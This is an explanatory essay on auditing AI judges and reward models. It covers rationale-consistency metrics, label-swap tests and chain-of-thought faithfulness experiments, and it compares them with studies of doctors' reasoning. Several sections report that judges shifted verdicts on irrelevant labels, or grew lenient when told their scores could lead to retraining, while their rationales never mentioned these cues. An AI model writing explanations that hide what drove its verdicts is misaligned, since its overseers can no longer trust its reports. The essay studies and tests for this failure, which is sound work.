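o3 wrote that at least two of A's ads were 110 to 120 characters long, which is true: the four ads have 119, 105, 90 and 120 characters. o3-mini came closest with its remark about B's heading, which earned nothing because it mentions the limit without checking it.

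The table lists the experts' complaints about hashtags and length separately, but they overlap, because all four of A's ads would have met the limit without their hashtags. The last reason is also a criticism of B, the response that won. GPT-5 keeps the faults that annotators found in either response, so a judge earns credit for noticing weaknesses in the winner too. A judge could list all four reasons, choose A, and still score 1. Rationale consistency therefore measures how many of the experts' criticisms a judge found, not how well those criticisms support the verdict.

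### How 19 models scored

Wang and colleagues tested 19 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The models' outcome accuracy ranged only from roughly 0.76 to 0.82, while their rationale consistency ranged from about 0.2 to about 0.4. o3-mini was nearly as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50 per cent lower. Gemini 3 Flash matched Gemini 3 Pro on accuracy but scored well below it on rationale consistency. o3-mini's low score shows only that its reasons rarely matched the experts', not that it was feigning anything, although the researchers' chart labels the area around it "The Deceptive Alignment Trap".

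The researchers checked the metric in two ways. They first replaced the evaluator, Qwen3 Plus, with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, and compared the scores that the two gave to the same judges. R squared was 0.983, where 1 would mean that one set of scores perfectly predicted the other. A judge's overall score therefore hardly depends on which of these evaluators does the matching. But both evaluators could still be matching reasons incorrectly, for example by accepting the same loose paraphrases. Because the scores are averages, they could also agree even if the evaluators matched individual reasons differently. A stronger test would have people match a sample of the lists by hand and compare their scores with the evaluator's.

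For the other check, the researchers built a second benchmark, CW-Atomic, from creative writing. A different group of annotators compared 350 pairs of texts, with three people to a pair, and the researchers discarded the pairs on which they disagreed, which left 207. Nine judges have published scores on both benchmarks:

| Judge | HelpSteer3-Atomic | CW-Atomic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.359 | 0.279 |
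| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.293 | 0.257 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.288 | 0.332 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.282 | 0.303 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.264 | 0.242 |
| GPT-4o | 0.253 | 0.222 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.242 | 0.190 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.217 | 0.191 |
| o3-mini | 0.205 | 0.177 |

The rank correlation between the columns is 0.85, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that the metric generalises. Most of this agreement comes from the weaker judges, which stay near the bottom of both lists. Among the top four on HelpSteer3-Atomic, the correlation is −0.6, because GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 drop below the other two. Four models are too few to support a firm conclusion, and some judges may be better at creative writing. Still, the evidence is weakest for telling strong models apart, which is the main use the researchers recommend for the metric.

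GPT-5's lead on HelpSteer3-Atomic also calls for some caution, because GPT-5 wrote the checklists. It could add details to vague comments, and it may match points more easily when it has phrased them itself. GPT-5 came third on CW-Atomic, where a different model, Gemini 3 Flash, tidied the annotators' comments, but the change of subject could explain that result equally well.

### Good arguments for wrong verdicts

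MetaJudge scores a judge against the experts' reasons but doesn't check whether the judge's own reasons fit its verdict. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) measured both. Its benchmark has 2,205 pairs of responses in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. For each pair, an annotator chose the better response or a tie on each of five criteria (relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality) and wrote a reason for each choice. The 11,025 reasons average about 30 words each.

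The researchers then had twelve language models judge the same pairs and explain their verdicts. To compare the explanations, they used a small model trained for natural language inference, which estimates how likely it is that one text implies or contradicts another. They calculated four main measures from these estimates, leaving out Yoruba because the model could recover the annotators' choices from their rationales only 56 per cent of the time, compared with 81 to 88 per cent in the other languages. The results below come from the set-up in which a judge assessed all five criteria in one reply. A verdict counts as correct if it matches the annotator's.

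| Measure | What it estimates | Correct verdicts | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | How often the judge's rationale implies its own verdict | 77.1 per cent | 65.8 per cent |
| Support | How far the human rationale implies the judge's sentences | 32.1 per cent | 10.4 per cent |
| Contradiction | How far the human rationale contradicts the judge's sentences | 7.1 per cent | 12.9 per cent |
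| Coverage | How far the judge's rationale implies the human's sentences | 35.9 per cent | 21.0 per cent |

Most rationales for wrong verdicts still supported those verdicts, but they had much less in common with the annotators' reasons. Comparing rationales with an expert's reasons therefore reveals a problem that checking them for self-consistency misses.

A rationale could pass the self-consistency test if it merely included the claim that B is better, so Mikhailov and colleagues deleted every sentence containing words such as "better", "preferred" or "equally". Among the rationales that still had text left, self-consistency on wrong verdicts fell only from 64.4 to 59.0 per cent. Most of these rationales therefore contained reasons for the wrong verdict as well as the verdict itself.

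The inference model makes mistakes, so members of the research team also read 390 of the judges' rationales in English, Norwegian and Urdu. Without seeing the instruction or the responses, they had to say which verdict each rationale supported. They identified the judge's verdict from 85 per cent of the rationales when it was correct and 87 per cent when it was wrong. When it was wrong, they identified the correct verdict from only 2 per cent of the rationales and could not decide on most of the rest. In this sample, therefore, a rationale's fit with its verdict was almost no help in telling whether the verdict was correct.

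This is to be expected of a judge that writes its reasons first and then follows them. If it overlooks an error in response B, it will write a favourable account of B and then choose B. The readers rarely found a rationale that contradicted its conclusion (1.8 per cent), so the judge in the leap-year example, which gave a good reason for A and then chose B, seems unusual.

The size of the gap depends on what counts as wrong. Only one annotator labelled each pair, a colleague or the team leader then reviewed the label, and the annotators clearly applied different standards. They called 95.1 per cent of the French pairs a tie on naturalness but only 2.5 per cent of the Hindi ones, although the French and Hindi instructions were translations of the same English set. The responses also varied, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

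Some of the "wrong" verdicts may therefore be reasonable. In one published example, the user asked about the unique selling points of an online survey tool. The annotator preferred response A because it was richer and more detailed. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred B because A listed benefits that any online software has, such as automatic updates, which would not distinguish the tool from its competitors. If that description of A is accurate, the judge's reason is at least as good as the annotator's. The five best judges also agreed more with one another (a kappa of 0.46) than with the annotators (0.28). The judges may share the same errors, or they may be noticing things that a single annotator missed. It is hard to tell which without a second annotator's independent label.

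### Why 0.4 is not an error rate

Rationale consistency measures how many of the experts' reasons a judge included, so a score of 0.4 does not mean that 60 per cent of the judge's verdicts are unsound. Braun and colleagues found that medical students gave incorrect explanations for 7 per cent of their correct diagnoses. That figure counts explanations that contain a false statement, so comparing it with the judge's score does not show that judges reason worse than the students.

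Two invented examples show how far these measures can diverge. In the first, the human experts gave five reasons, and the AI judge lists two of them plus three other true points. Its rationale consistency is only 0.4, yet the coders in Munich would have accepted its explanation. In the second, the judge lists all three of the experts' reasons and adds two false ones. The coders would have rejected this explanation, although it scores 1.0. Rationale consistency does not penalise false reasons, except that they use up places on the list. The two figures also cover different cases, since the 7 per cent includes only correct diagnoses, while rationale consistency is an average over both right and wrong verdicts.

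The North Dakota scorecard, on which students averaged 3.9 out of 10 for justification, is a closer medical equivalent of rationale consistency because both mostly measure omissions. But the scorecard also penalised wrong reasons, which rationale consistency does not, so the similarity between the students' 3.9 out of 10 and a rationale consistency of 0.4 means little.

PRIMEAPE's results show why auditors need to measure false or unsupported reasons separately from missing ones. When judges assessed one criterion at a time, their rationales were twice as long as when they assessed all five together. Coverage of the annotators' reasons rose slightly, from 29.4 to 31.1 per cent, but support for the judges' reasons fell from 22.5 to 12.7 per cent, because the annotators had not given most of the added reasons.

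The spurious correctness rate that Lai and colleagues use is closer to the medical error rate because it covers only correct verdicts. A rationale passes their check only if it includes all the decisive factors in the reference explanation. On HelpSteer3 cases, rationales failed this check for 11.7 per cent of GPT-5's correct verdicts when the model reasoned at length before answering, and for 20.5 per cent of those from its chat version. Extended reasoning also lowered the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a small Qwen model, but it raised the rate for DeepSeek-V3.2 on all three benchmarks, from 24.9 to 29.5 per cent on HelpSteer3.

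Even these rates can't be compared directly with the 7 per cent, because a rationale containing only true statements still fails this test if it leaves out the decisive factor. Gemini 3 Pro, which set and marked the test, also had the lowest failure rate of any judge, at 5.6 per cent.

It would be more informative to compare the score of 0.4 with a human expert's score. One of MetaJudge's cases suggests what that might be. A user claimed that a "Geoffrey Hurd" had admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher, and three evaluators criticised a response which suggested that Geoffrey Howe, one of Thatcher's ministers, may have described himself as "mesmerized". Their combined comments gave three reasons: the response had no source for this, it didn't directly reject the claim about hypnosis, and it digressed into the difference between metaphor and fact. The third evaluator's comment, as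 printed, gives only the first reason, so it would score 0.33 against the combined list, which is lower than GPT-5's average. This is only one comment, and the evaluator hadn't been asked for five reasons, but researchers could score each evaluator against the others across the whole dataset. If the evaluators typically scored 0.4, the best AI judges would already agree with the experts as much as the experts agree with each other.

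### Valid reasons that nobody wrote down

The same case shows that a judge can get no credit for a true observation. One evaluator had pointed out that Hurd's first name was actually Douglas. (Douglas Hurd was Thatcher's last foreign secretary, so the user had probably confused two ministers.) GPT-5 left this remark out of the checklist because it did not criticise either response. When GPT-5 later acted as a judge, one of its criticisms was that the response had turned to Howe and overlooked Douglas Hurd. The point was relevant, and a human had also noticed it, but it matched nothing on the checklist. GPT-5 still scored 100 per cent because its other reasons covered all three items. A judge that had devoted more of its own list of reasons to such points would have scored lower.

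A checklist is less suitable when two responses differ in many small ways, because careful experts may mention different faults and a judge may reasonably mention others. It works better when one response contains a single decisive error, since the experts should all name it and a judge that misses it has probably reasoned badly. But HelpSteer3-Atomic excludes cases with fewer than three reasons, so it would probably exclude the leap-year question, which a single fact settles.

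*Judging the Justification* (2026) proposes dropping the reference list and assessing a rationale by whether it gives valid, well-supported reasons for the verdict. This would credit good reasons that no human had thought of, but it also makes the evaluator's job harder. Under MetaJudge, the evaluator only has to recognise when two sentences make the same point, which a fairly weak model may be able to do. Without a list, it has to judge whether the point is true and whether it matters. Jin and colleagues' physicians had the same difficulty, since those who answered fewer questions correctly also found fewer flaws.

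A rubric lets experts specify what a good answer needs without prescribing a single line of argument. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) draws on medical education and AI research to design one for language models that answer clinical questions. It has seven domains: factual accuracy, reasoning process, diagnostic reasoning, reasoning about time, uncertainty, safety and communication. Most have several parts, which a rater scores from 1 to 5. Before anyone sees a model's response, the case writers list the essential findings and actions and the acceptable alternatives. A response that takes a different route still gets credit if it covers the same decisions or offers a defensible equivalent.

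The rubric scores false statements and omissions separately. The chest pain essay that gave the correct diagnosis of unstable angina but omitted the possibility of a tear in the aorta could score 4 for factual accuracy and no more than 2 for completeness. A single average would hide this difference, so Jiang and colleagues recommend reporting the separate scores. They also flag safety-critical errors, such as recommending a drug the patient must not take, and the flag stays in place regardless of the response's other scores.

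Nobody has yet tested whether different raters would score a response the same way. Jiang and colleagues point out that trained examiners reached only fair to good agreement with an earlier tool for assessing doctors' reasoning, and this rubric has many more parts. To use it for AI judges, researchers would also have to replace its clinical domains and write a key for each case. But its separate scores for accuracy and completeness would be useful for a rationale like o3-mini's, which includes several true statements about the ads but omits the important ones.

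All of these methods assess the reasons a judge wrote, whether or not it used them to reach its verdict. Mikhailov and colleagues found that asking judges for rationales changed the quality of their verdicts only slightly on average. On macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to A, B and ties, scores rose by 1.4 points when judges assessed all the criteria together and fell by 1.5 points when they assessed them one by one. This is consistent with many judges reaching much the same verdict with or without written reasons, though an average can hide larger changes in individual cases. o3 might have preferred the second set of ads for its tidy headings, listed the character limit because it is the kind of reason an expert would give, and still scored 0.75. Jiang and colleagues note that ruling this out would require changing or removing a piece of evidence and checking whether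 the model's conclusion changes too.

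## Testing whether the stated reasons produced the verdict

A judge's chain of thought resembles a clinician's think-aloud report, but it can also affect the verdict directly. A language model generates text one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, so reasons written before the verdict become part of the input that produces it. They may still have no effect, because the input also includes the two responses and any labels on them. Many judge prompts ask for the verdict first, and an explanation written afterward can't have produced the verdict but can at best describe what did.

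If developers train a judge's chain of thought by rewarding explanations that readers find convincing, the judge will learn to write convincing explanations, whether or not these describe what drives its verdicts. Auditors can change a detail of the case and run the judge again. They can also delete the reasons in the chain of thought, cut them short or replace them with false ones, and see whether the verdict changes.

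### Swapping the labels

A cue-swap experiment tests whether an irrelevant label changes a judge's verdict and whether the judge's explanation cites the label as a reason. The tester takes two responses to the same question and attaches a label to each, for example "written recently (in 2025)" and "written a long time ago (in 1950)". The judge picks one as better and explains why. The tester then swaps only the labels and runs the judge again.

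The verdict shift rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes after the swap. The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of rationales that explicitly mention the label. In an invented test with ten pairs, response 1 carries the recent date in the first run and response 2 carries it in the second:

| Pairs | First run | Second run | What the judge did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Response 1 | Response 2 | Chose the recent date both times |
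| 5 to 7 | Response 1 | Response 1 | Kept its choice |
| 8 | Response 2 | Response 1 | Chose the old date both times |
| 9 and 10 | Response 2 | Response 2 | Kept its choice |

Five of the ten verdicts flipped, so the verdict shift rate is 50 per cent. If two of the judge's 20 rationales mention a date, the acknowledgment rate is 10 per cent.

Half of those rationales come from pairs on which the swap did not change the verdict. A judge that mentioned the date exactly when it changed the verdict would therefore score only 50 per cent, which makes middling rates hard to interpret. A rate of zero is clearer because it means the judge never mentioned the date, even when the date decided the verdict.

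### Six judges and six kinds of label

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, ran this experiment on six judges. The six kinds of label gave a response's date, its source (a human, an expert, a language model or unknown), or its author's age, gender, ethnicity or education. For each arrangement of labels, a judge compared 100 pairs of explanations from ELI5, a collection of plain-language answers from Reddit, or 100 pairs of stories from the creative-writing benchmark LitBench. The table shows the results for five of the judges when the researchers swapped the dates. Positive shifts are towards the recent date.

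| Judge | Explanations: shift (points) | Explanations: acknowledged | Stories: shift (points) | Stories: acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0 per cent | 16 | 0 per cent |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0 per cent | 9 | 1 per cent |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46 per cent | 31 | 0 per cent |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57 per cent | 29 | 5 per cent |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0 per cent | 14 | 0 per cent |

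The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted its verdicts by 71 points on the stories and never mentioned a date. Gemma and Qwen often mentioned the date when comparing explanations but hardly ever when comparing stories, although the labels moved their verdicts almost as much. Across all the labels and judges, the average shift was larger for stories (23 points against 18), while the average acknowledgment rate was lower (2 per cent against 10). A developer who finds that a judge's rationales acknowledge the labels on factual questions therefore cannot assume that they will do so for creative writing.

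Judges also mentioned labels that had no visible effect. On the explanations, Qwen referred to the author's ethnicity in 46 per cent of its rationales and Gemma in 25 per cent, but their verdicts shifted by only −3 and 0 points. The acknowledgment rate counts any explicit reference, so it doesn't distinguish a judge that relies on a label from one that mentions it without using it.

The shifts in the table are net differences, not the verdict shift rates defined above. Marioriyad and colleagues define the rate in their text as the share of verdicts that flip, but the captions to their results describe the share of pairs on which the judge chose the first response under one arrangement of labels minus the share under the other. In the ten-pair example, the judge chose response 1 seven times in the first run and four times in the second, a net difference of 30 points. Half the verdicts flipped,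 but pair 8 flipped in the opposite direction from the other four and cancelled out one of them.

*The Silent Judge*, an earlier, two-judge version of the study, gives the underlying rates for GPT-4o. GPT-4o chose the first explanation in 72 per cent of pairs when that explanation carried the recent date, and in 42 per cent when it carried the old one. With 100 pairs, a drop from 72 to 42 could result from anywhere between 30 and 86 flips.

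A net difference is good evidence that a judge leans towards a label, since random flips tend to cancel out. But it can miss a judge that favours a label on some questions and penalises it on others. Gender labels produced net shifts of −6 to 4 points, so Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that the judges are effectively insensitive to gender. The figures would look the same if a judge preferred men's answers about engines and, equally often, women's answers about childcare.

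A date may also be relevant. An explanation of genetics from 1950 is probably out of date, so a judge that treats the label as accurate has some reason to prefer the newer one. It also has some reason to prefer an answer labeled as an expert's. That label moved GPT-4o's verdicts by 18 points when the other answer was labeled as coming from an unknown source. This helps justify the verdicts, but it makes leaving the date out of the stated reasons harder to justify, because a judge with a good reason to consider the date could have given that reason.

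The prompt in these experiments lists the verdict before the reason, so a judge that followed this order chose before it began to explain, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did. The results are therefore weaker evidence about judges that reason first.

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested three judges, including one of that kind, a small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The judges had to label responses as safe or unsafe, and their prompts included an added sentence about what would follow from the scores, such as retraining for the model that wrote the responses. On two safety benchmarks, all three judges became slightly more lenient on average, again measured as a net difference. A keyword search of 4,560 chains of thought from the reasoning judge found no mention of the added sentence. But the search terms included ordinary words such as "consequence"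 and "production", which should sometimes appear by chance in thousands of discussions of harmful requests. A count of exactly zero therefore suggests that the search missed some matches, though the true rate of mentions may well be low.

### How newer judges respond to planted cues

All of these judges are old by late 2026. In October, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five recent ones: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. It also tested GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same prompts for comparison. The cues included the order of the responses, a claim that most people prefer one of them, the name of a famous model, invented citations, padding and an emotional tone.

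To correct for noise, the researchers gave the judge each original prompt twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed with the cue. If a cue changes 20 verdicts in 100 and repetition alone changes 9, the excess is 11. The correction can be large, since Claude Haiku 5.5 changed about 9 per cent of its verdicts on repetition in the more varied of the two question sets.

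After this correction, swapping the order of the responses changed 37 and 21 verdicts in 100 for the two older judges, but at most 6 for the newer ones. Famous model names and claims about majority opinion no longer clearly affected the newer judges, but emotional tone and citations affected them as much as the older ones. Averaged over all the tests, the excess was 8.7 for GPT-4o and between 8.6 and 11.3 for the 2026 judges, so by this measure the newer judges are no more robust overall.

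Some of what the tests count as bias may be good judgement. Padding adds nothing, so the newer judges had reason to mark responses down for it, and an invented citation deserves distrust. The emotional rewrites may also have made the answers less clear. Lukassen and colleagues measured only the verdicts, not the short explanations the judges also wrote, so it remains unclear whether recent judges are any more likely than GPT-4o to mention the cues that influence them.

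### Fixing the evidence before the scores

Tapwal and colleagues compared explanations as well as verdicts, including cases in which the verdict stayed the same. Their judges were five small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each judge compared pairs of summaries under five conditions:

| Condition | What the judge sees |
|---|---|
| Blind | No labels |
| Truth | Labels that show which kind of system wrote each summary |
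| Flip | The same labels, reversed |
| Placebo | A credible badge that carries no information |
| Reveal-after | Reversed labels, followed by the true ones after the first verdict |

In most of the tests, both summaries were paraphrases with the same content, written by the same language model. A tie was therefore the right answer, and no difference in quality could explain a preference.

When the judge saw reversed labels but kept its blind verdict, its explanation still changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. These scores are hard to take literally. Each is calculated as (1 − c)/2, where c is the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the two explanations. Unrelated texts, with a similarity of 0, would score 0.5, so a score of 0.78 would put the two explanations closer to opposites, which is unlikely for two justifications of the same choice.

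Another measure was meant to test whether the wording shifted towards the label. It scores an explanation 1 if it is closer to a description of the favoured label and 0 if it is closer to a description of the other. Explanations that ignored the labels might average about 0.5, and no judge scored above roughly 0.43. Comparing explanations when the verdict stays the same is sensible, but these measures aren't yet strong evidence that the labels shaped the explanations. A simpler check would be to have people read the explanations without the labels and guess which label each summary had.

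In the reveal-after condition, the judges changed between 76 and 85 per cent of their verdicts once they saw the true labels, although the summaries were the same. Some of these changes may have come simply from the request to judge again. The experiment can't rule this out because no condition repeated the old labels at that stage.

Tapwal and colleagues also tested a remedy called Proof-Before-Preference, which works in three steps:

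1. The judge writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of each summary. It supports every note with a quoted passage and gives no verdict.
2. The protocol locks the notes, and the judge scores each criterion from 0 to 5 using only what they contain.
3. The combined scores determine the verdict, and the final justification may refer only to the locked notes.

With this procedure, the judges changed only 5 to 22 per cent of their verdicts after the reveal. Locking the notes stops a judge from picking a winner first and then finding evidence to suit, but the labels can still influence the notes because the published prompt shows them while the judge is writing. A judge that favours one label could quote the best passages of one summary and the worst of the other, and every later step would follow correctly from that selection.

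Part of the improvement may also come from the judges calling more ties. Under the ordinary prompt, they almost never called a tie in the blind condition, even though the summaries had the same content. With locked notes, they called a tie in 82 to 94 per cent of cases. Ties were correct here, but a judge that calls them so readily might miss small, real differences elsewhere.

Naming the criteria without locking the evidence could strengthen a judge's preference for padded summaries. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, its share of the verdicts rose by 4 to 11 points under the ordinary prompt and by 9 to 14 points under a prompt that listed the same four criteria. With locked notes, it rose by no more than 2 points. A judge asked to assess completeness may be more likely to treat padding as a strength.

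Judges can also set their criteria in advance. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had judges write one rubric for each question and reuse it for every pair of answers. The judges then contradicted themselves 16 per cent less often when the order of the answers changed. Without a fixed rubric, judges seem to shift their criteria to suit each pair, so reasons that look sensible in each case may not reflect any stable standard.

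### Removing, cutting and corrupting the rationale

An auditor can also leave the case alone and change the rationale, most simply by asking for a verdict without one. Feng and colleagues did this with 650 questions, each with six answers, which judges compared in pairs and in both orders. The six answers came from models of very different ability in the easy version and from a single model in the hard version. The judges had originally given a detailed explanation before each verdict, and the researchers then told them to give only the verdict.

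Most judges became less consistent without written reasons. On the hard version, Qwen3-30B's consistency measure worsened by 52 per cent, while a few of the strongest judges, including DeepSeek-V3, held steady or improved. Writing reasons therefore helped the weaker judges. But a judge can be equally consistent with and without reasons and still choose different winners, so a test of faithfulness should compare the verdicts case by case. A drop in consistency also does not show that the judge used the particular reasons it wrote, because the extra text may have helped only by giving the model more steps to compute an answer.

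Lukassen and colleagues report a comparison that points the same way. When told that most people preferred the worse response, Qwen3.8-27B, which explained its verdicts, changed 6 in 100 verdicts beyond those expected by chance. Two models built on it that return only probabilities changed 26 and 27 in 100, respectively. The missing explanation may have made them easier to sway, but they had also been trained further and received the request in a different form, either of which could also explain the difference.

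The effect of removing the reasoning also depends on the task. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) found that reasoning helped judges on mathematics and code, where they had to check intermediate steps. On factual recall, it made little difference and sometimes did harm by introducing irrelevant considerations. If a verdict stays the same without the reasoning, that is therefore weak evidence that the judge didn't rely on its stated reasons. For example, a judge comparing two answers about the capital of France may rely on the same fact whether or not it writes it down.

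In 2023, Lanham and colleagues proposed finer tests for chains of thought. In one, the tester cuts the reasoning off at successive points and forces an answer each time. If a judge already gives its final verdict after the first of five sentences, the other four probably contributed nothing. In another, the tester corrupts the reasoning and lets the model finish from there.

Suppose the judge in the leap-year case writes that A counts 29 February and B leaves it out. The tester swaps the letters, so that the rationale now has B counting the day and A leaving it out. If the judge then picks B, its verdict depends on the written rationale, even when the rationale is false. If it still picks A, it may have ignored the rationale, or it may have reread the responses and corrected the mistake. Switching to B is therefore the stronger evidence of faithfulness, but it also shows that the judge is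 easier to mislead, and a developer could reasonably prefer a judge that still picks A.

A rationale can pass all these tests and still hide a shortcut. An "expert" label on A might lead the judge to look for strengths in A, write them down, and choose A because of them. Deleting the rationale could then change the verdict, which would correctly suggest that the reasons mattered, but the judge would have looked for those reasons because of the label. Detecting this requires a test that moves the label.

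### Whether silence about a cue is unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that critics infer too much when a chain of thought doesn't mention a cue. A vast number of influences act at once in a model's computation, and a short text has to leave most of them out, so a chain of thought that omits one may be incomplete without being unfaithful.

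Their experiments used multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. When small models switched to the hinted answer, at least 80 per cent of their chains of thought did not mention the hint. The researchers then replaced each chain that omitted the hint with three dots. In many settings, more than 20 per cent of the answers changed, and in one 60 per cent did, which means that some chains had affected the answer without mentioning the hint.

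Zaman and Srivastava also estimated how much of the hint's influence passed through the text. The method, causal mediation analysis, combines prompts and chains of thought from different runs. Applied to a judge and an "expert" label on response A, it might produce these invented figures:

| Label in the prompt | Rationale | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Written without the label | 0.40 |
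| Present | Written without the label | 0.55 |
| Absent | Written with the label | 0.60 |

The label's direct effect is to raise the probability by 0.15 when the rationale stays the same. Its indirect effect is the 0.20 increase caused by the rationale written under its influence, measured with the label removed. In the experiments with the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three question sets.

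In a further experiment, the researchers gave the models many attempts at each question. For Gemma 3 4B, the chance that at least one of 16 hint-following chains mentioned the professor was close to 0.9. They take the rise with more attempts as a sign that the single chains were incomplete. But the chance rises with more attempts for any model that mentions the hint at all. If each chain had only a 13 per cent chance of mentioning it, the chance for 16 would be

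1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

and 87 per cent of the individual chains would still be silent. When the hint took the form of metadata or a visual marker, extra attempts barely helped the small models. Labels on responses are arguably closer to metadata than to a professor's advice.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that when a rationale omits a cue, the reasons it does state can still have contributed to the verdict. This is only a limited defense of AI judges, because people read a rationale to find out whether the verdict rests on the quality of the responses. If a judge chose a story for its date and the rationale only praises its prose, the reader will be misled whether we call the rationale unfaithful or incomplete. Even a one-sentence explanation should mention a factor that reverses the verdict. An indirect effect doesn't excuse the judge either, because it means the label biased the reasons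 as well as the choice.

The objection is stronger for pairs on which the verdict didn't flip, because the label may have had little or no influence there and a brief rationale can fairly omit it. Researchers should therefore report acknowledgment separately for the flipped pairs. They also need a reliable way to detect acknowledgment. Zaman and Srivastava used a language model to find mentions of the hint, but it identified only 31 per cent of those that people had found, and only 36 per cent of the mentions it reported were genuine. Their main findings held when they kept only chains that contained none of the hint's words.

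### Cues that nobody plants

Cue swaps are good at exposing a verdict that depends on something the rationale leaves out, but they don't test whether the stated reasons are sound. A judge that hasn't learned about leap years could prefer the same answer in every run, however the answers are labeled, and accurately report its reason, that February always has 28 days.

These tests also find only what the tester thinks to vary. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), which examines the model's internal activity, notes that almost all research on biased judges instead changes the input and observes the output. With that method, a tester can discover a preference for recent dates only after deciding to vary the date. If a judge favours answers that begin by restating the question, the six kinds of label that Marioriyad and colleagues used would not reveal it, and a tester reading a rationale that never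 mentions the habit would have no reason to look for it. Labels are also the easiest cues to test, because a tester can move them without changing the responses. Length, tone and layout are part of the text, so changing them may also change its quality.

Even a well-chosen cue can mislead a tester who adds it only to the better responses or only to the worse ones. Lukassen and colleagues added an invented citation to one response in each pair and gave the pairs to eight models that return a probability for each response and no explanation. The typical model's accuracy rose from 66 to 81 per cent when the citation was on the worse response and fell to 41 per cent when it was on the better one. The judges were favouring whichever response had no citation, but a tester who had added citations only to the worse responses would have concluded that citations made the judges more accurate.

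## Inferring what drives verdicts when no reasons are given

A scalar reward model outputs a score without reasons, so an auditor must infer from many scores which features of the responses affect them. Researchers have studied doctors this way since the 1950s, in what is called clinical judgement analysis or policy capturing. Each doctor judges a long series of written cases, and a regression estimates how much weight that doctor gives to each cue, such as the patient's age or blood pressure. Researchers can then ask the doctor which cues mattered and compare the answers with the estimated weights.

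### Stated and tacit policies

In *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995) asked 35 general practitioners in and around Plymouth how likely they were to prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs to each of the same 130 imaginary patients. Each patient was described by 13 cues, and the doctors answered by clicking on a line from 0 to 100 per cent. The researchers generated the cues at random so that no two correlated above 0.20. They ran a separate regression for each doctor, in which a weight of 0 means that a cue made no difference to the doctor's answers and a weight of 1 or −1 means that it alone determined them. Afterwards, the doctors rated how much each cue had influenced them.

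| Cue | Said it made them more likely to prescribe (of 34) | Decisions clearly showed this (of 33) | Mean weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| High cholesterol | 34 | 31 | 0.38 |
| Diabetes | 28 | 20 | 0.15 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 | 0.06 |
| Signs of arteriosclerosis | 28 | 6 | 0.09 |
| Smoking | 11 | 3 | −0.09 |

The doctors accurately described how they used cholesterol, but most of those who said they considered family history showed no clear sign of doing so. Doctors were usually right when they said a cue had made no difference, but their claims to have used a cue were weak evidence that they had. Evans and colleagues suggest that the doctors knew these risk factors mattered but could not weigh so many at once.

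Some of the gap may be statistical. With 130 cases and 13 cues, a weight probably had to reach about 0.15 to count as significant, so a doctor who gave family history a little weight would appear to have ignored it.

Although smoking raises the risk of heart disease, eleven of the doctors were clearly less likely to prescribe to smokers, and three were more likely to. Some said the drug would be wasted on a smoker, while others hoped to make the patient quit first. Backlund, Skånér and colleagues found the same split when they had 20 Swedish doctors think aloud (*GPs' decisions on drug treatment for patients with high cholesterol values*, 2004).

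### The lens model

The method comes from the lens model of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, in which people cannot observe what they are judging and must infer it from imperfect cues. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (2013) illustrates it with physicians who examined biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and judged how severe each case was. Researchers then compared the judgements with how long the patients lived. As *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (2026) sets out, the usual version of the model consists of two regressions on the same cues:

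outcome = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + error

judgement = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + error

Each b measures how well a cue predicts the outcome, and each w measures how much the judge relies on that cue. The correlation between judgement and outcome is called achievement. It is the closest equivalent of an AI judge's outcome accuracy, and like accuracy, it can be high even if the judge relies on a shortcut.

Evans and colleagues could estimate only the second equation because their patients were imaginary and had no outcomes. Their results therefore show that doctors misdescribed their own policies, but not which doctor's policy was best.

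### Regressing reward on features

To capture a reward model's policy, an auditor measures how the two responses in each pair differ on every feature of interest and regresses the margin on those differences. Suppose that one response in each pair is correct and the other is wrong, and that for an invented reward model the regression gives

m = 0.8 + 0.02d

where m is the margin in favour of the correct answer, and d is how many more words that answer has. The reward model adds 0.8 for being correct and 0.02 for every extra word. If the correct answer is 50 words longer, the margin is 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8 and the verdict is right. If it is 50 words shorter, the margin is 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2 and the verdict is wrong. A lead of more than 40 words is enough to make a wrong answer win.

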